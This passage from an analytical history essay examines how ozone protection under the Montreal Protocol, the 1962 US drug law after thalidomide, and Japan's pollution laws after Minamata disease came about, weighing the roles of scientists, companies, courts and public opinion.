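Once the sprays had gone, most Americans lost interest. CFCs were still used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and the solvents for cleaning circuit boards, where no cheap replacement existed. In October 1980 EPA proposed to freeze production. DuPont and other makers and users set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist. In November Ronald Reagan won the presidency. His first head of EPA, Anne Gorsuch, had little enthusiasm for further rules and also tried to weaken the limits on lead. Meanwhile, the academy's estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1983.

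A clause in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 kept ozone protection on the federal agenda by requiring EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger public health. The agency did not need proof of damage. Roger Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, credits the wording largely to Radford Byerly, who worked for the House science committee. In the early 1980s Representative Thomas Luken and Senator Lloyd Bentsen tried to remove the duty to act, but Senator Robert Stafford led the opposition that stopped them.

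NRDC then sued EPA in 1984, and the agency settled. Pielke and Betsill (1997) argue in *Policy for science for policy* that this lawsuit brought the United States back into serious international talks. Several years of pressure from other countries had not done so. As with lead, a small group of lawyers used a statute to make a reluctant agency act. They depended on Byerly and on the legislators who had voted for the clause and later defended it.

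In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which the United Nations Environment Programme had been preparing since 1981. It committed them to share research and take suitable measures, but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica had been disappearing every spring since at least 1981. Japanese scientists had published low readings the year before without recognising their importance. NASA images showed the loss as an "ozone hole", which was easier to picture than a gradual decline.

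Nobody had predicted the hole or could yet prove that CFCs caused it. Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators, and Lee Thomas, now head of EPA, still pressed for deep cuts. Thomas argued that society could not afford to experiment with the atmosphere. Some of Reagan's Cabinet objected, but the president overruled them, according to the National Security Archive (2015), which published records of the dispute. Senator John Chafee introduced ozone bills, and Benedick told him at a May 1987 hearing that they had helped the negotiations.

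DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it opposed every restriction until September 1986, when it announced that it supported an international limit on production. European producers accepted a limit only if it left room for growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the end. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that the treaty had imposed real costs to prevent dangers that were still theoretical.

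The treaty's rules made it easy to strengthen. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that a two-thirds vote of the members can speed up a phase-out and binds even those that voted against it. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Members have since stopped about 99% of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, report that the Antarctic hole has begun to heal but warn of unexpected new emissions of several banned gases.

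### Whether scientists persuaded governments

Peter Haas used this history to test his theory of epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share beliefs about causes and policy aims. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), based on more than 35 interviews, he argued that atmospheric scientists and officials who agreed with them informed governments and companies, helped write policy and took over some decision-making channels. In his view, their greatest achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, which changed the choices open to everyone else.

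Events inside DuPont support him. In June 1986 two of the company's scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran models similar to those in a recent international assessment. They found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption, and senior managers accepted their advice to limit production. McFarland later became the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, which reported in March 1988 that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%. Less than a week later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

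But much the same network of scientists had existed between 1980 and 1984, when American policy made no progress. Haas also counted sympathetic officials as members of the community. That makes its influence harder to test, because the community gets credit for decisions its own members made.

The extent of agreement among experts is also disputed. In 2025 the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for American judges. One chapter uses ozone to illustrate how science works. In *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* (2026), Pielke argues that the chapter presents too tidy a progression from research to consensus to policy. He points out that governments adopted the Vienna Convention before scientists announced the ozone hole, and that the National Academy of Sciences' estimates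 of the danger fell for much of the preceding decade.

Pielke also points out that the chapter dates the discovery of the ozone hole to eight years after Molina and Rowland's paper, when it was eleven. He adds that the chapter cites a later case, in which NRDC accused EPA of breaching the Protocol, as evidence that courts treat ozone depletion as established, but does not mention that NRDC lost. The court ruled against NRDC because it held that decisions taken under the treaty were not American law.

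Pielke is right that proof CFCs caused the ozone hole came only after diplomats had signed the Montreal Protocol. He goes too far if he means that expert agreement mattered little. The federal agencies waited for the academy's report before banning sprays, and the academy's later reports lowered the estimate of the harm but did not disprove the mechanism. Officials in 1987 had good reason to believe that rising CFC production would destroy ozone, even though they did not know how fast.

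The political scientist Karen Litfin made a different objection to Haas in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that the science did not dictate a policy, and that much depended on the brokers who selected findings and framed them for governments. The choice between a freeze and a deep cut illustrates her point. DuPont's scientists asked how much ozone the world would lose at different levels of production, and recommended holding production where it was. EPA's staff asked how far production would have to fall to stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere, and their answer was 85%.

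Both groups accepted the same chemistry. CFCs last so long that they build up in the air like water in a bath with a very small drain. If the tap adds 100 litres an hour and the drain removes 15, holding the tap steady lets the level keep rising, and the flow must fall by 85% to stop it. Focusing on the amount of CFCs in the air therefore made the freeze on emissions look inadequate. The image of the ozone hole similarly changed what seemed urgent, without officials having to blame the hole on CFCs. The framing worked only because scientists had already established that chlorine destroys ozone.

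### What DuPont wanted

DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, so its change of position mattered a great deal. Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that the company broke a united industry front. He argues that chemical companies had "technological power" because governments had no research programmes of their own and depended on companies to find substitutes. DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s.

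Maxwell and Briscoe explain why a treaty restricting CFCs could suit DuPont. The end of CFC spray cans had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and fewer companies could make them. Selling half the volume at five times the price would bring in two and a half times the revenue. Customers would not pay more while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

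Some writers add that DuPont's CFC patents were expiring, but its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this had no influence. More importantly, the possibility of profit cannot explain DuPont's change in 1986, because that possibility had existed for years. By Pielke's account, DuPont had identified one leading substitute by 1976 and patented a way to make it by 1980, but in 1980 it was helping to organise the opposition to EPA, and soon afterwards it stopped funding the research. By 1986 the hole had revived public attention, EPA was working on new rules, and DuPont expected strict American limits if it did nothing. DeSombre adds that American companies preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors over a national law that would not.

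Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, described a chicken-and-egg situation in which companies would not produce substitutes without regulation and governments hesitated to regulate without the promise of substitutes. DuPont's support made the treaty much easier to agree on, but its managers wanted a slower phase-out than the EPA did, and they argued in 1987 that the science justified a limit, not an immediate cut. They also misjudged the market. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaners instead of waiting for a new DuPont solvent, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs.

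### What the public contributed

Andersen, Rockström and colleagues give consumers a leading role in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* and credit them with making bans possible in several countries. Stephen Andersen helped replace CFCs, so he knows the history well but is also describing his own side's success. The account fits 1975 far better than 1987. In a poll taken in December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it, and more were worried about farm runoff and contaminated tap water.

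Pielke considers the poll compelling evidence that governments can act on an issue that isn't a top public priority. The Senate was then considering the treaty, which it approved unanimously a few months later. The poll does show that the public was paying ozone little attention compared with other issues. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because the government had already signed the treaty, which may have reassured people. Nor does a middling rank mean that voters would have forgiven a government for doing nothing about the ozone hole. Campaigners also pressured companies directly. In 1986 schoolchildren and environmentalists confronted McDonald's over its CFC foam packaging, and 79 environmental groups called for a complete phase-out within ten years.

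The earlier boycott may have mattered more to the treaty than anything the public did in 1987, though the boycotters can hardly have intended this. It began the fall in demand that left DuPont with too many factories and a less profitable product to defend. Together with the ban, it also meant that the United States had already made the easiest reduction. According to a Pacific Northwest Laboratory report, other countries could meet the Protocol's first cuts simply by restricting aerosols, but the United States could not because it had already done so. American companies therefore had to cut CFCs in refrigerators, foam and solvents, where they were harder to replace, which gave the companies good reason to want foreign competitors under the same limits.

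## Thalidomide and the 1962 US drug law

In 1938, Congress began requiring American drug companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it, whereas CFC makers could sell their gases until somebody built a case against them. Congress acted after elixir sulfanilamide, a poisonous liquid medicine, killed more than 100 people in 1937. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Frances Kelsey, who became an FDA medical officer in 1960, understood that a drug had once got through because somebody missed the deadline.

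Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes two more gaps in the earlier law. The FDA could not demand evidence that a drug worked. And while an application was pending, a company could give the drug to any number of "qualified" doctors for testing, with practically no supervision. The doctors had no legal duty to tell their patients that the drug was experimental.

### How Kelsey held the drug back

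The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sleeping pill, in West Germany in 1957, at first without a prescription. Many women took it for morning sickness. According to the historian Cheryl Warsh (2018), the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States on 12 September 1960. Frances Kelsey had started work at the Food and Drug Administration six weeks earlier, and her supervisors gave her the file because they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill.

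In recollections the FDA later published, Kelsey said that she and the two other reviewers all found problems. Lee Geismar, a chemist who had trained in Germany, noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations and had unanswered questions about the chemistry. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival on large doses might be little evidence that it was safe. Kelsey thought most of the 30 or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies.

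She could not refuse the application because, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains, a refusal required proof that the drug was unsafe, and she had none. But a reviewer could send a letter declaring an application incomplete and listing what was missing. The company then had to resubmit, and the agency had another 60 days. Without the first such letter, Merrell could have begun selling thalidomide in mid-November 1960, in time for Christmas, which it considered the best season for sedatives.

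The delay allowed time for evidence of harm to emerge. Early in 1961 Kelsey found a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, the company's contact with the FDA, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. Murray went to Europe and reported that the effect was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey was unimpressed, and in May she wrote to him that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage without disclosing it properly.

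The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Doctors at the FDA had also recently learned that newborn babies could not break down some drugs that adults tolerated. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy and would not do another study, though it offered to print a warning on the label. In September 1961 it brought its investigators to a meeting to press its case. Kelsey recalled that they stopped criticising the FDA once someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

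Kelsey never claimed to have foreseen that thalidomide would cause missing limbs. According to the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, a critique of American drug regulation, there is no reason to think the FDA would never have approved the drug. That is plausible, since Merrell had already accepted a warning about pregnancy. Her requests kept thalidomide off sale for about a year, during which doctors elsewhere discovered the harm it caused.

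### The birth defects and the American samples

In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked thalidomide to a cluster of very rare birth defects. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) quotes the FDA's description of hands and feet "projecting directly from the shoulders and hips". The link was hard to see because the drug harmed the fetus at doses that barely affected the mother.

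According to Kelsey, the German researcher H. Weicker had suspected the drug and written to American hospitals to ask whether they had seen more such births. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any. But Weicker had the impression, which a letter from the German manufacturer also gave, that thalidomide was already on sale throughout the United States. The defects should then have been common there, so he concluded that the drug could not be the cause.

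On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German company was withdrawing thalidomide. Merrell sent warnings in December, but only to a limited group such as the 30 or 40 doctors it had named in its application, and the FDA assumed nobody else had the pills. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had spent six weeks in Germany, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories of the affected children. Five days later the FDA asked Merrell for a complete list of doctors, which had more than 1,000 names. Merrell's sales staff had been telling doctors that approval was close and that they did not need to worry much about keeping records.

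According to Seidman, more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets went to about 20,000 patients, including 624 whom doctors reported as pregnant. The FDA traced ten affected births to these tablets and about seven more to pills women obtained abroad. For decades, most accounts gave 17 as the American toll.

Jennifer Vanderbes, a novelist and journalist, accepted that figure when she began a book about Kelsey. Then she came across a fundraising page for an American survivor who wanted to meet others. According to the publisher's summary of her book, *Wonder Drug*, Merrell's supposed trials lasted more than five years and reached hundreds of pregnant women. In a Scientific American interview, *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide's Secret History and Harms in the U.S.*, she estimated that the drug injured a couple of hundred Americans, about as many as in Canada, where it was legally on sale. Doctors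 on Merrell's list had passed pills to colleagues who were not on it, and many later denied having given them to anyone. One family took years to find the nurse who admitted handing the mother an envelope of thalidomide.

Her estimate is uncertain because other causes can produce similar defects and few survivors have records. But the official figure was always a minimum. Kelsey did not claim that the FDA had found every case, and nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused. Her review stopped Merrell from selling thalidomide, but the law gave her no control over the samples.

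### Kefauver's bill and the Washington Post

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, before Merrell applied. The hearings dealt mainly with money, according to the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies patented minor variations on existing drugs and promoted them with exaggerated claims to doctors, who chose the drugs but did not pay for them. Kefauver wanted to shorten patents, lower prices, restrict marketing and make companies prove that their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962, other senators had nearly gutted his bill in committee.

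One of his aides then told *The Washington Post* about Kelsey. In Nieman Reports, the reporter Morton Mintz recalled that a colleague had already passed on the tip. An editor who wanted an interviewer with a capacity for outrage gave it to Mintz, who had never written about drugs. On 15 July the paper published "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market", in which Mintz wrote that a government doctor's "skepticism and stubbornness" had prevented the birth of hundreds or thousands of children without arms and legs.

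President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, although the list of that year's winners was already public. She later learned that Kefauver's staff had put her name forward. According to the Cato Institute, Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak within a few weeks. Congress passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it as the Kefauver–Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962.

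| | Under the 1938 law | After the 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Automatic unless the FDA objected in time | Only when the FDA approves |
| Evidence | Safety | Safety, and effectiveness shown in well-controlled studies |
| Tests on people | Practically unsupervised | Company submits its plans first, and the FDA can stop the tests |
| Patients in tests | No duty to tell them the drug was experimental | Informed consent, with some exceptions |
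| Prescription drug advertising | Federal Trade Commission | FDA |

Senator Jacob Javits of New York added the consent rule at the last minute. FDA inspectors had just visited the doctors on Merrell's list and found that many patients did not know they were taking an unapproved drug. The final law did not include Kefauver's plans to shorten patents and cut prices, although his hearings had begun with prices.

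### Whether the agency or the scandal passed the law

EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* presents the law as a response to public outcry. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives most of the credit to the FDA and its allies in Congress. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review by a former FDA employee, summarizes his argument that the agency had sought wider powers before the disasters of both 1937 and 1962 and had helped draft the reform bill that was failing in Congress. Carpenter calls Mintz's story "a carefully timed leak". He also argues that, by recalling the elixir and questioning thalidomide, the FDA had shown Congress it could use new powers competently.

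The dates support part of each account. The German company withdrew thalidomide in November 1961. In the spring of 1962, Taussig described the deformities to a large meeting of doctors and to a House committee considering stronger drug laws. Yet the bill was still failing that summer. It advanced only after a newspaper told millions of people about a disaster that had nearly reached them, in a story with a villain and a heroine. Kefauver's staff timed the story, but they needed a scandal to rouse a public that had lost interest in drug prices. Peltzman, who thought the law was a mistake, also doubted that Congress would have passed it without thalidomide.

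Congress would probably have acted even without the three years of hearings, since West Germany and Britain also reformed their drug laws after thalidomide. But the American law might well have been narrower, because the demand for proof of effectiveness came from Kefauver's complaint about overpriced drugs. The Cato Institute goes too far in arguing that, because thalidomide worked as a sedative, the law had almost nothing to do with the tragedy. According to the FDA, Kefauver added provisions that the agency had drafted specifically to prevent another thalidomide. The rules on testing and consent addressed the way the pills had reached American women.

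Carpenter's emphasis on reputation needs qualifying, because much of the FDA's popular reputation came from the thalidomide episode and so cannot explain it. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he calls Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide the most vivid event in building the agency's good name with the public. The FDA may, however, have had standing with legislators and scientists before 1962.

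Another new reviewer in Kelsey's place might have let the 60 days run out. Merrell could pester Kelsey but could not dismiss her, because she was a civil servant. Even so, she said she had accepted the medal on behalf of many federal workers. Vanderbes agrees that Kelsey spared thousands of babies, but calls her fame "an orchestrated event". The story of a disaster averted helped to pass the law, but it also discouraged people from looking for the Americans the drug had injured. The government never prosecuted Merrell, although Vanderbes says the FDA recommended criminal charges. Vanderbes also says the United States is the only developed country that gives its thalidomide survivors no support.

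### Peltzman's criticism

Peltzman argued that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, he projected forward the pre-1962 relationship between the number of new drugs and the growth of prescriptions and of spending on doctors. This predicted about 41 a year. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

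A drop in new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, as Kefauver had thought many were. Peltzman tested this by comparing demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. If companies had been fooling doctors, sales should have dropped as doctors learned which drugs didn't work, but he found little change. Seidman summarises Peltzman's estimates as a saving of about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, against losses of $300–400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information and $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases.

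Seidman reports that policy officials received this work very coldly. They had some grounds for doubt, because the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman replied that his model accounted for that fall and predicted a recovery, but the prediction is based on only 15 years of data.

His test of usefulness is weaker still, because steady sales do not show that a drug worked. Seidman points out that doctors learn little about a drug from their own patients without large controlled experiments, and that they depend heavily on what the manufacturer tells them. A doctor could prescribe a worthless pill for years because most patients got better anyway. After 1962 the FDA removed older drugs that had proved ineffective, which suggests there was more waste to prevent than Peltzman believed.

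The British comparison is harder to dismiss, and he was probably right that the law kept some useful drugs from patients. Later work has not settled the question. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought very large net benefits. The reviewer in Asterisk accepts that long FDA reviews have delayed treatments, but argues that the agency's demand for proof made controlled trials standard and that the United States no longer lags behind Europe.

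Patients who would have benefited from a drug that no company developed cannot know who they are, so they are even less likely to organise than the victims of a hidden poison. People with cancer and AIDS, however, knew they were ill, and in the 1980s they demanded faster access to experimental medicines. The FDA began to let some patients have unapproved drugs and to accept fewer trials. Many histories credit the activists with forcing these changes, while Carpenter thinks the agency made concessions skilfully to protect its reputation and power.

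## Minamata disease and Japan's pollution laws

The fishing families of Minamata, a factory town on the southern Japanese island of Kyushu, also knew that they were ill. Their government took twelve years to say publicly what had poisoned them, and many people in the area still dispute with it whether they count as victims. The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease* tells the story largely from the victims' side. One of its three authors, the physician Masazumi Harada, began studying patients in 1961 and later went abroad with them to publicise their case.

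### How mercury reached people

Minamata depended on Chisso, a chemical company whose factory paid half of the local taxes. From 1932 the factory used a mercury catalyst to make acetaldehyde, a raw material for plastics. Some of the mercury turned into methylmercury, which the factory released into the bay with its wastewater. Fish and shellfish absorbed it, and local people ate them every day. Methylmercury attacks the nervous system, causing numbness, clumsy movement, slurred speech, a narrowed field of vision and, in severe cases, death.

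The factory made 9,159 tonnes of acetaldehyde in 1940 and 45,200 tonnes in 1960. In 1951 it changed one of the chemicals used in the process. By one estimate, the amount of methylmercury in its waste rose more than eightfold from 1951 to 1959.

Fishermen noticed the damage first. Their catch fell from an average of 459 tonnes a year in 1950–53 to 96 tonnes in 1956. Cats that ate the fish had convulsions and died, and in 1954 a newspaper reported a plague of mice in one village. Chisso dismissed the fishermen's complaints as unscientific. On 1 May 1956 its own hospital told the public health centre about young children who could no longer walk or speak properly. By the end of August the hospital's doctors had found 30 cases, 11 of them fatal.

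That November, researchers at Kumamoto University reported that the disease was not contagious. The patients had eaten fish contaminated by a heavy metal, and waste from the Chisso factory was the suspected source. This was probably enough evidence to act on, since Shizuoka Prefecture had used the Food Sanitation Act against poisonous shellfish in 1950 without knowing what the poison was. Kumamoto Prefecture asked the health ministry whether it could use the Act too, and the ministry replied in September 1957 that there was no clear evidence that all the fish in the bay were poisonous. When a lawyer later asked the official responsible why he had gone beyond the law to import polio vaccine during an epidemic but had not used an existing law in Minamata, he answered that "Chisso never existed behind the polio outbreak".

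### Cat 400 and the contract of December 1959

The university researchers did not know what processes the factory used. When they asked in 1957, Chisso mentioned vinyl chloride but not acetaldehyde, which led them to investigate the wrong process. They fed cats manganese, thallium and selenium without reproducing the disease. Then a visiting British neurologist and a Kumamoto pathologist both noticed that the patients' symptoms matched published cases of methylmercury poisoning. On 22 July 1959 the group announced that the cause was mercury, most likely in an organic form such as methylmercury.

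Hajime Hosokawa, the director of Chisso's hospital, could test the factory's waste directly. He had cat number 400 fed waste water from the acetaldehyde process every day for 78 days, and on 7 October 1959 he found that it had the disease. One cat is a small sample, but the experiment linked the illness to a particular drain, which the university had not done. Hosokawa told the factory's managers, who kept the result secret and stopped his experiments. They let him resume in 1960, and more cats fell ill. He left the company in 1962 without publishing, because his employer controlled both the laboratory and the results.

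Hosokawa had already warned Chisso once, when it moved the acetaldehyde drain from the bay to the mouth of the Minamata River in September 1958. He objected to the move and said that any new patients there would prove that the waste was to blame. New patients began to appear there the following March.

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which wanted the plastics industry to grow, defended Chisso. At a meeting of ministries on 11 November 1959, its representative argued that nobody had fallen ill near other factories using the same process, and that nobody had shown how the inorganic mercury Chisso used could become organic. The next day a health ministry committee named organic mercury as the cause but did not mention Chisso's factory, because an official had told the committee's representative not to. The health ministry then dissolved the committee.

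Fishermen were demanding that the factory shut down until it had cleaned up its waste, and patients were holding a sit-in at its gates. In December Chisso installed a treatment plant, but it could not remove methylmercury. The patients signed a contract under which Chisso paid "sympathy money" of 300,000 yen for a death, 100,000 yen a year to an adult victim and 30,000 yen a year to a child. In return they gave up any further claim, even if the factory's waste later proved to be the cause of the disease. Chisso had known for more than two months that a cat fed the factory's wastewater, cat 400, had developed the disease.

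### Niigata and the recognition of 1968

Over the next few years, several well-known scientists in Tokyo offered other explanations. One professor blamed amines, a group of organic chemicals, and another blamed rotten fish, although even poor families in Minamata ate their fish fresh. A committee chaired by the president of the Japanese Medical Association, with Chisso as its main sponsor, disputed the mercury theory. The historian Timothy George notes that this campaign relied heavily on the idea that scientists from the capital were more trustworthy than those from a provincial university.

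Kumamoto's dean of medicine refused to join the committee. His successor joined it in 1961 and accepted Chisso's money. When a newspaper reported in 1963 that Professor Katsuro Irukayama had found a methylmercury compound in the factory's sludge, the new dean reprimanded him and telephoned Chisso to apologise. The proof was then almost complete, but the government did not have to act on it.

Independent doctors made mistakes too. In 1961 Harada met two brothers with identical symptoms. Their mother said doctors had diagnosed cerebral palsy in the younger one because he had never eaten fish. She believed he had absorbed the mercury from her meals before he was born. Harada dismissed this as a layperson's fancy, because doctors then believed that the placenta kept poisons out. Autopsies of two infants proved her right, and in December 1962 doctors diagnosed 17 children as poisoned in the womb.

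In 1965 doctors at Niigata University, on the other side of the country, found the same disease along the Agano River. Showa Denko, the second-largest maker of acetaldehyde, had a factory upstream. The outbreak refuted MITI's argument that no other factory had produced such patients. Niigata Prefecture surveyed the people living along the river, which Kumamoto Prefecture had failed to do. Showa Denko blamed farm chemicals, but in April 1967 a government team blamed the factory. Victims sued that year.

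On 26 September 1968 the government finally declared that methylmercury from the two factories had caused both outbreaks. Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde in May because the process was obsolete. In *Minamata Disease The History and Measures*, Japan's Ministry of the Environment says the discharges ended in principle in 1966, when Chisso completed a system for recirculating its waste water. The scare in Niigata may therefore have helped Minamata, but no court or regulator ever ordered Chisso to stop making acetaldehyde.

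In *Lessons from Minamata Disease and Mercury Management in Japan* (2011), the ministry accepts that the authorities should have recognised around November 1959 that Chisso was very likely the source. It suggests that they delayed because they feared for the local economy and national growth. The booklet also cites a 1991 study that put the cost of the damage around Minamata Bay at 12.6 billion yen a year, about 100 times Chisso's yearly spending on pollution control.

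### Four lawsuits

In June 1969 some Minamata patients sued Chisso, while others chose official mediation. The plaintiffs had allies that the protesters of 1959 had lacked. Local people had formed a citizens' council, and one of the factory's unions had said it was ashamed of having done nothing. A book about the victims by the writer Michiko Ishimure made them known across the country.

Jun Ui, an engineering student, supplied evidence. In 1962 he and the photographer Shisei Kuwabara visited a doctor at the factory and found notes on the cat experiments. Kuwabara photographed the notes while the doctor was out of the room. Hosokawa confirmed that they were genuine, and Ui described them in a magazine. In 1970 Hosokawa, who was dying of lung cancer, testified from his hospital bed.

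The case was the last of Japan's "four big pollution lawsuits" to start and the last to finish. The victims won all four.

| Disease | Cause | Defendant | Suit | First judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niigata Minamata disease | Methylmercury in a river | Showa Denko | 1967 | 1971 |
| Yokkaichi asthma | Sulphurous smoke from a petrochemical complex | Six companies | 1967 | 1972 |
| Itai-itai disease, which makes bones brittle | Cadmium from a mine, in water and rice | Mitsui Mining & Smelting | 1968 | 1971 |
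| Minamata disease | Methylmercury in the sea | Chisso | 1969 | 1973 |

On 20 March 1973 the Kumamoto District Court ordered Chisso to pay damages and struck down the sympathy-money contract as contrary to public morals. The plaintiffs then joined another group of patients, who had been camping at Chisso's Tokyo headquarters since late 1971 to demand direct talks. In July Chisso agreed to pay each officially certified patient between 16 and 18 million yen, plus medical costs and an annuity, and promised the same to anyone certified later. The lowest payment was more than 50 times what the company had paid for a death in 1959, before allowing for inflation.

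Almeida and Stearns (1998), in *Political Opportunities and Local Grassroots Environmental Movements*, conclude that the victims succeeded because they used disruptive tactics and because the political environment had changed. The results of two sit-ins support this conclusion. One in 1959 won a small payment with a gagging clause, and one in 1973 helped win a generous settlement. But by 1973 the patients also had the government's admission of the cause and a court judgment, so the comparison cannot show how much the protest added.

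The American legal scholar Frank Upham, who analysed the four suits, thought the plaintiffs wanted a public finding of wrongdoing as much as money. He later argued that officials responded by creating compensation and mediation schemes that moved such disputes out of the courts and under their own control.

### Whether courts, victims or voters came first

The laws that cut pollution across Japan came before any of the four judgments. In late 1970 a session of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that became known as the Pollution Diet passed or revised 14 laws. It deleted a clause in the main pollution law that had required environmental protection to be in harmony with economic growth. It also let prefectures set stricter limits than the national ones and made it a crime to endanger health through pollution. The government created an Environment Agency in July 1971. The first judgment, on itai-itai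 disease, came in June 1971, so the laws cannot have been a response to defeats in court, though the hearings had kept the victims in the newspapers.

Voters had already begun to punish the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in the cities. In 1967 Ryokichi Minobe won the governorship of Tokyo with Socialist and Communist support, and in 1969 Tokyo adopted pollution rules stricter than the national ones. Yokohama's opposition mayor made factories sign pollution agreements. In the summer of 1970 smog made pupils at a Tokyo school ill. Local elections were due the following April.

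The Liberal Democrats had won the December 1969 national election comfortably, so they were not about to lose power. They were probably more worried about losing more cities, which would make the 1970 laws a fairly clear case of latent public power. Even after the laws passed, an opposition candidate who campaigned against pollution became governor of Osaka in 1971. But voters also cared about welfare and housing, so these election results are not a clean measure of anger about pollution. In *The Formation of State Actor-Social Movement Coalitions and Favorable Policy Outcomes*, Stearns and Almeida (2004) trace Japan's policies to several coalitions between protest movements and state agencies, rather than to either side alone.

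In Minamata itself, democracy worked against the victims for years. The fishing families were a poor minority in a company town, and their neighbours shunned them, at first for fear of infection and later out of resentment at their compensation. Between 1950 and 1970, residents four times elected a mayor, Hikoshichi Hashimoto, who had developed the acetaldehyde process and managed the factory. A majority whose jobs depended on Chisso had little reason to vote to stop it, whereas city dwellers elsewhere could back the victims without giving anything up and were breathing dirty air themselves.

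The victims acted first, but they achieved little in 1959, when hardly anyone outside Kumamoto paid attention. Public opinion in the rest of the country was the main force behind the pollution laws of 1970, while the court did most to make Chisso pay compensation. George's 2001 history, *Minamata*, presents the struggle as a test of Japan's postwar democracy, in which citizens had to make institutions work for them.

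### Who counts as a victim

Compensation depended on certification, which a governor granted on the advice of a medical committee. In 1971 the new Environment Agency told committees to accept patients who had eaten contaminated fish and showed typical signs of poisoning, even if the signs might have another cause. Applications rose sharply after the 1973 agreement. In 1977 the agency began to require a combination of symptoms, so numbness alone was no longer enough. The next year Kumamoto Prefecture, whose governor decided on certification, started borrowing money to lend to Chisso so that the company could stay solvent and pay certified patients.

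Officials had reason to be cautious, because numbness has many causes and is hard to attribute to mercury in any one person. But they never properly surveyed the exposed population, which would have shown how much more common numbness was there. In 1985, after a high court criticised the rules, the agency called in eight specialists, who endorsed them after a seven-hour closed meeting. The Japanese Society of Psychiatry and Neurology reviewed the rules in 1998 and found that no medical evidence supported them. Committees did not even apply the rules faithfully. By one researcher's count, 944 applicants met the 1977 standard, but only 316 of them had certificates by 1992.

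In 1995 the government brokered a settlement that gave about 10,000 uncertified people 2.6 million yen each if they dropped their claims. Neither Chisso nor the state admitted liability. A group that had moved to the Osaka area refused and continued its lawsuit. In October 2004 the Supreme Court awarded damages to 51 people and held the state and Kumamoto Prefecture liable for a quarter of the compensation because they had failed to stop the poisoning. According to the European Environment Agency chapter, the ruling declared the 1977 criteria invalid. Japan's Ministry of the Environment says only that the court took a different view from the compensation law, and the ministry kept the criteria.

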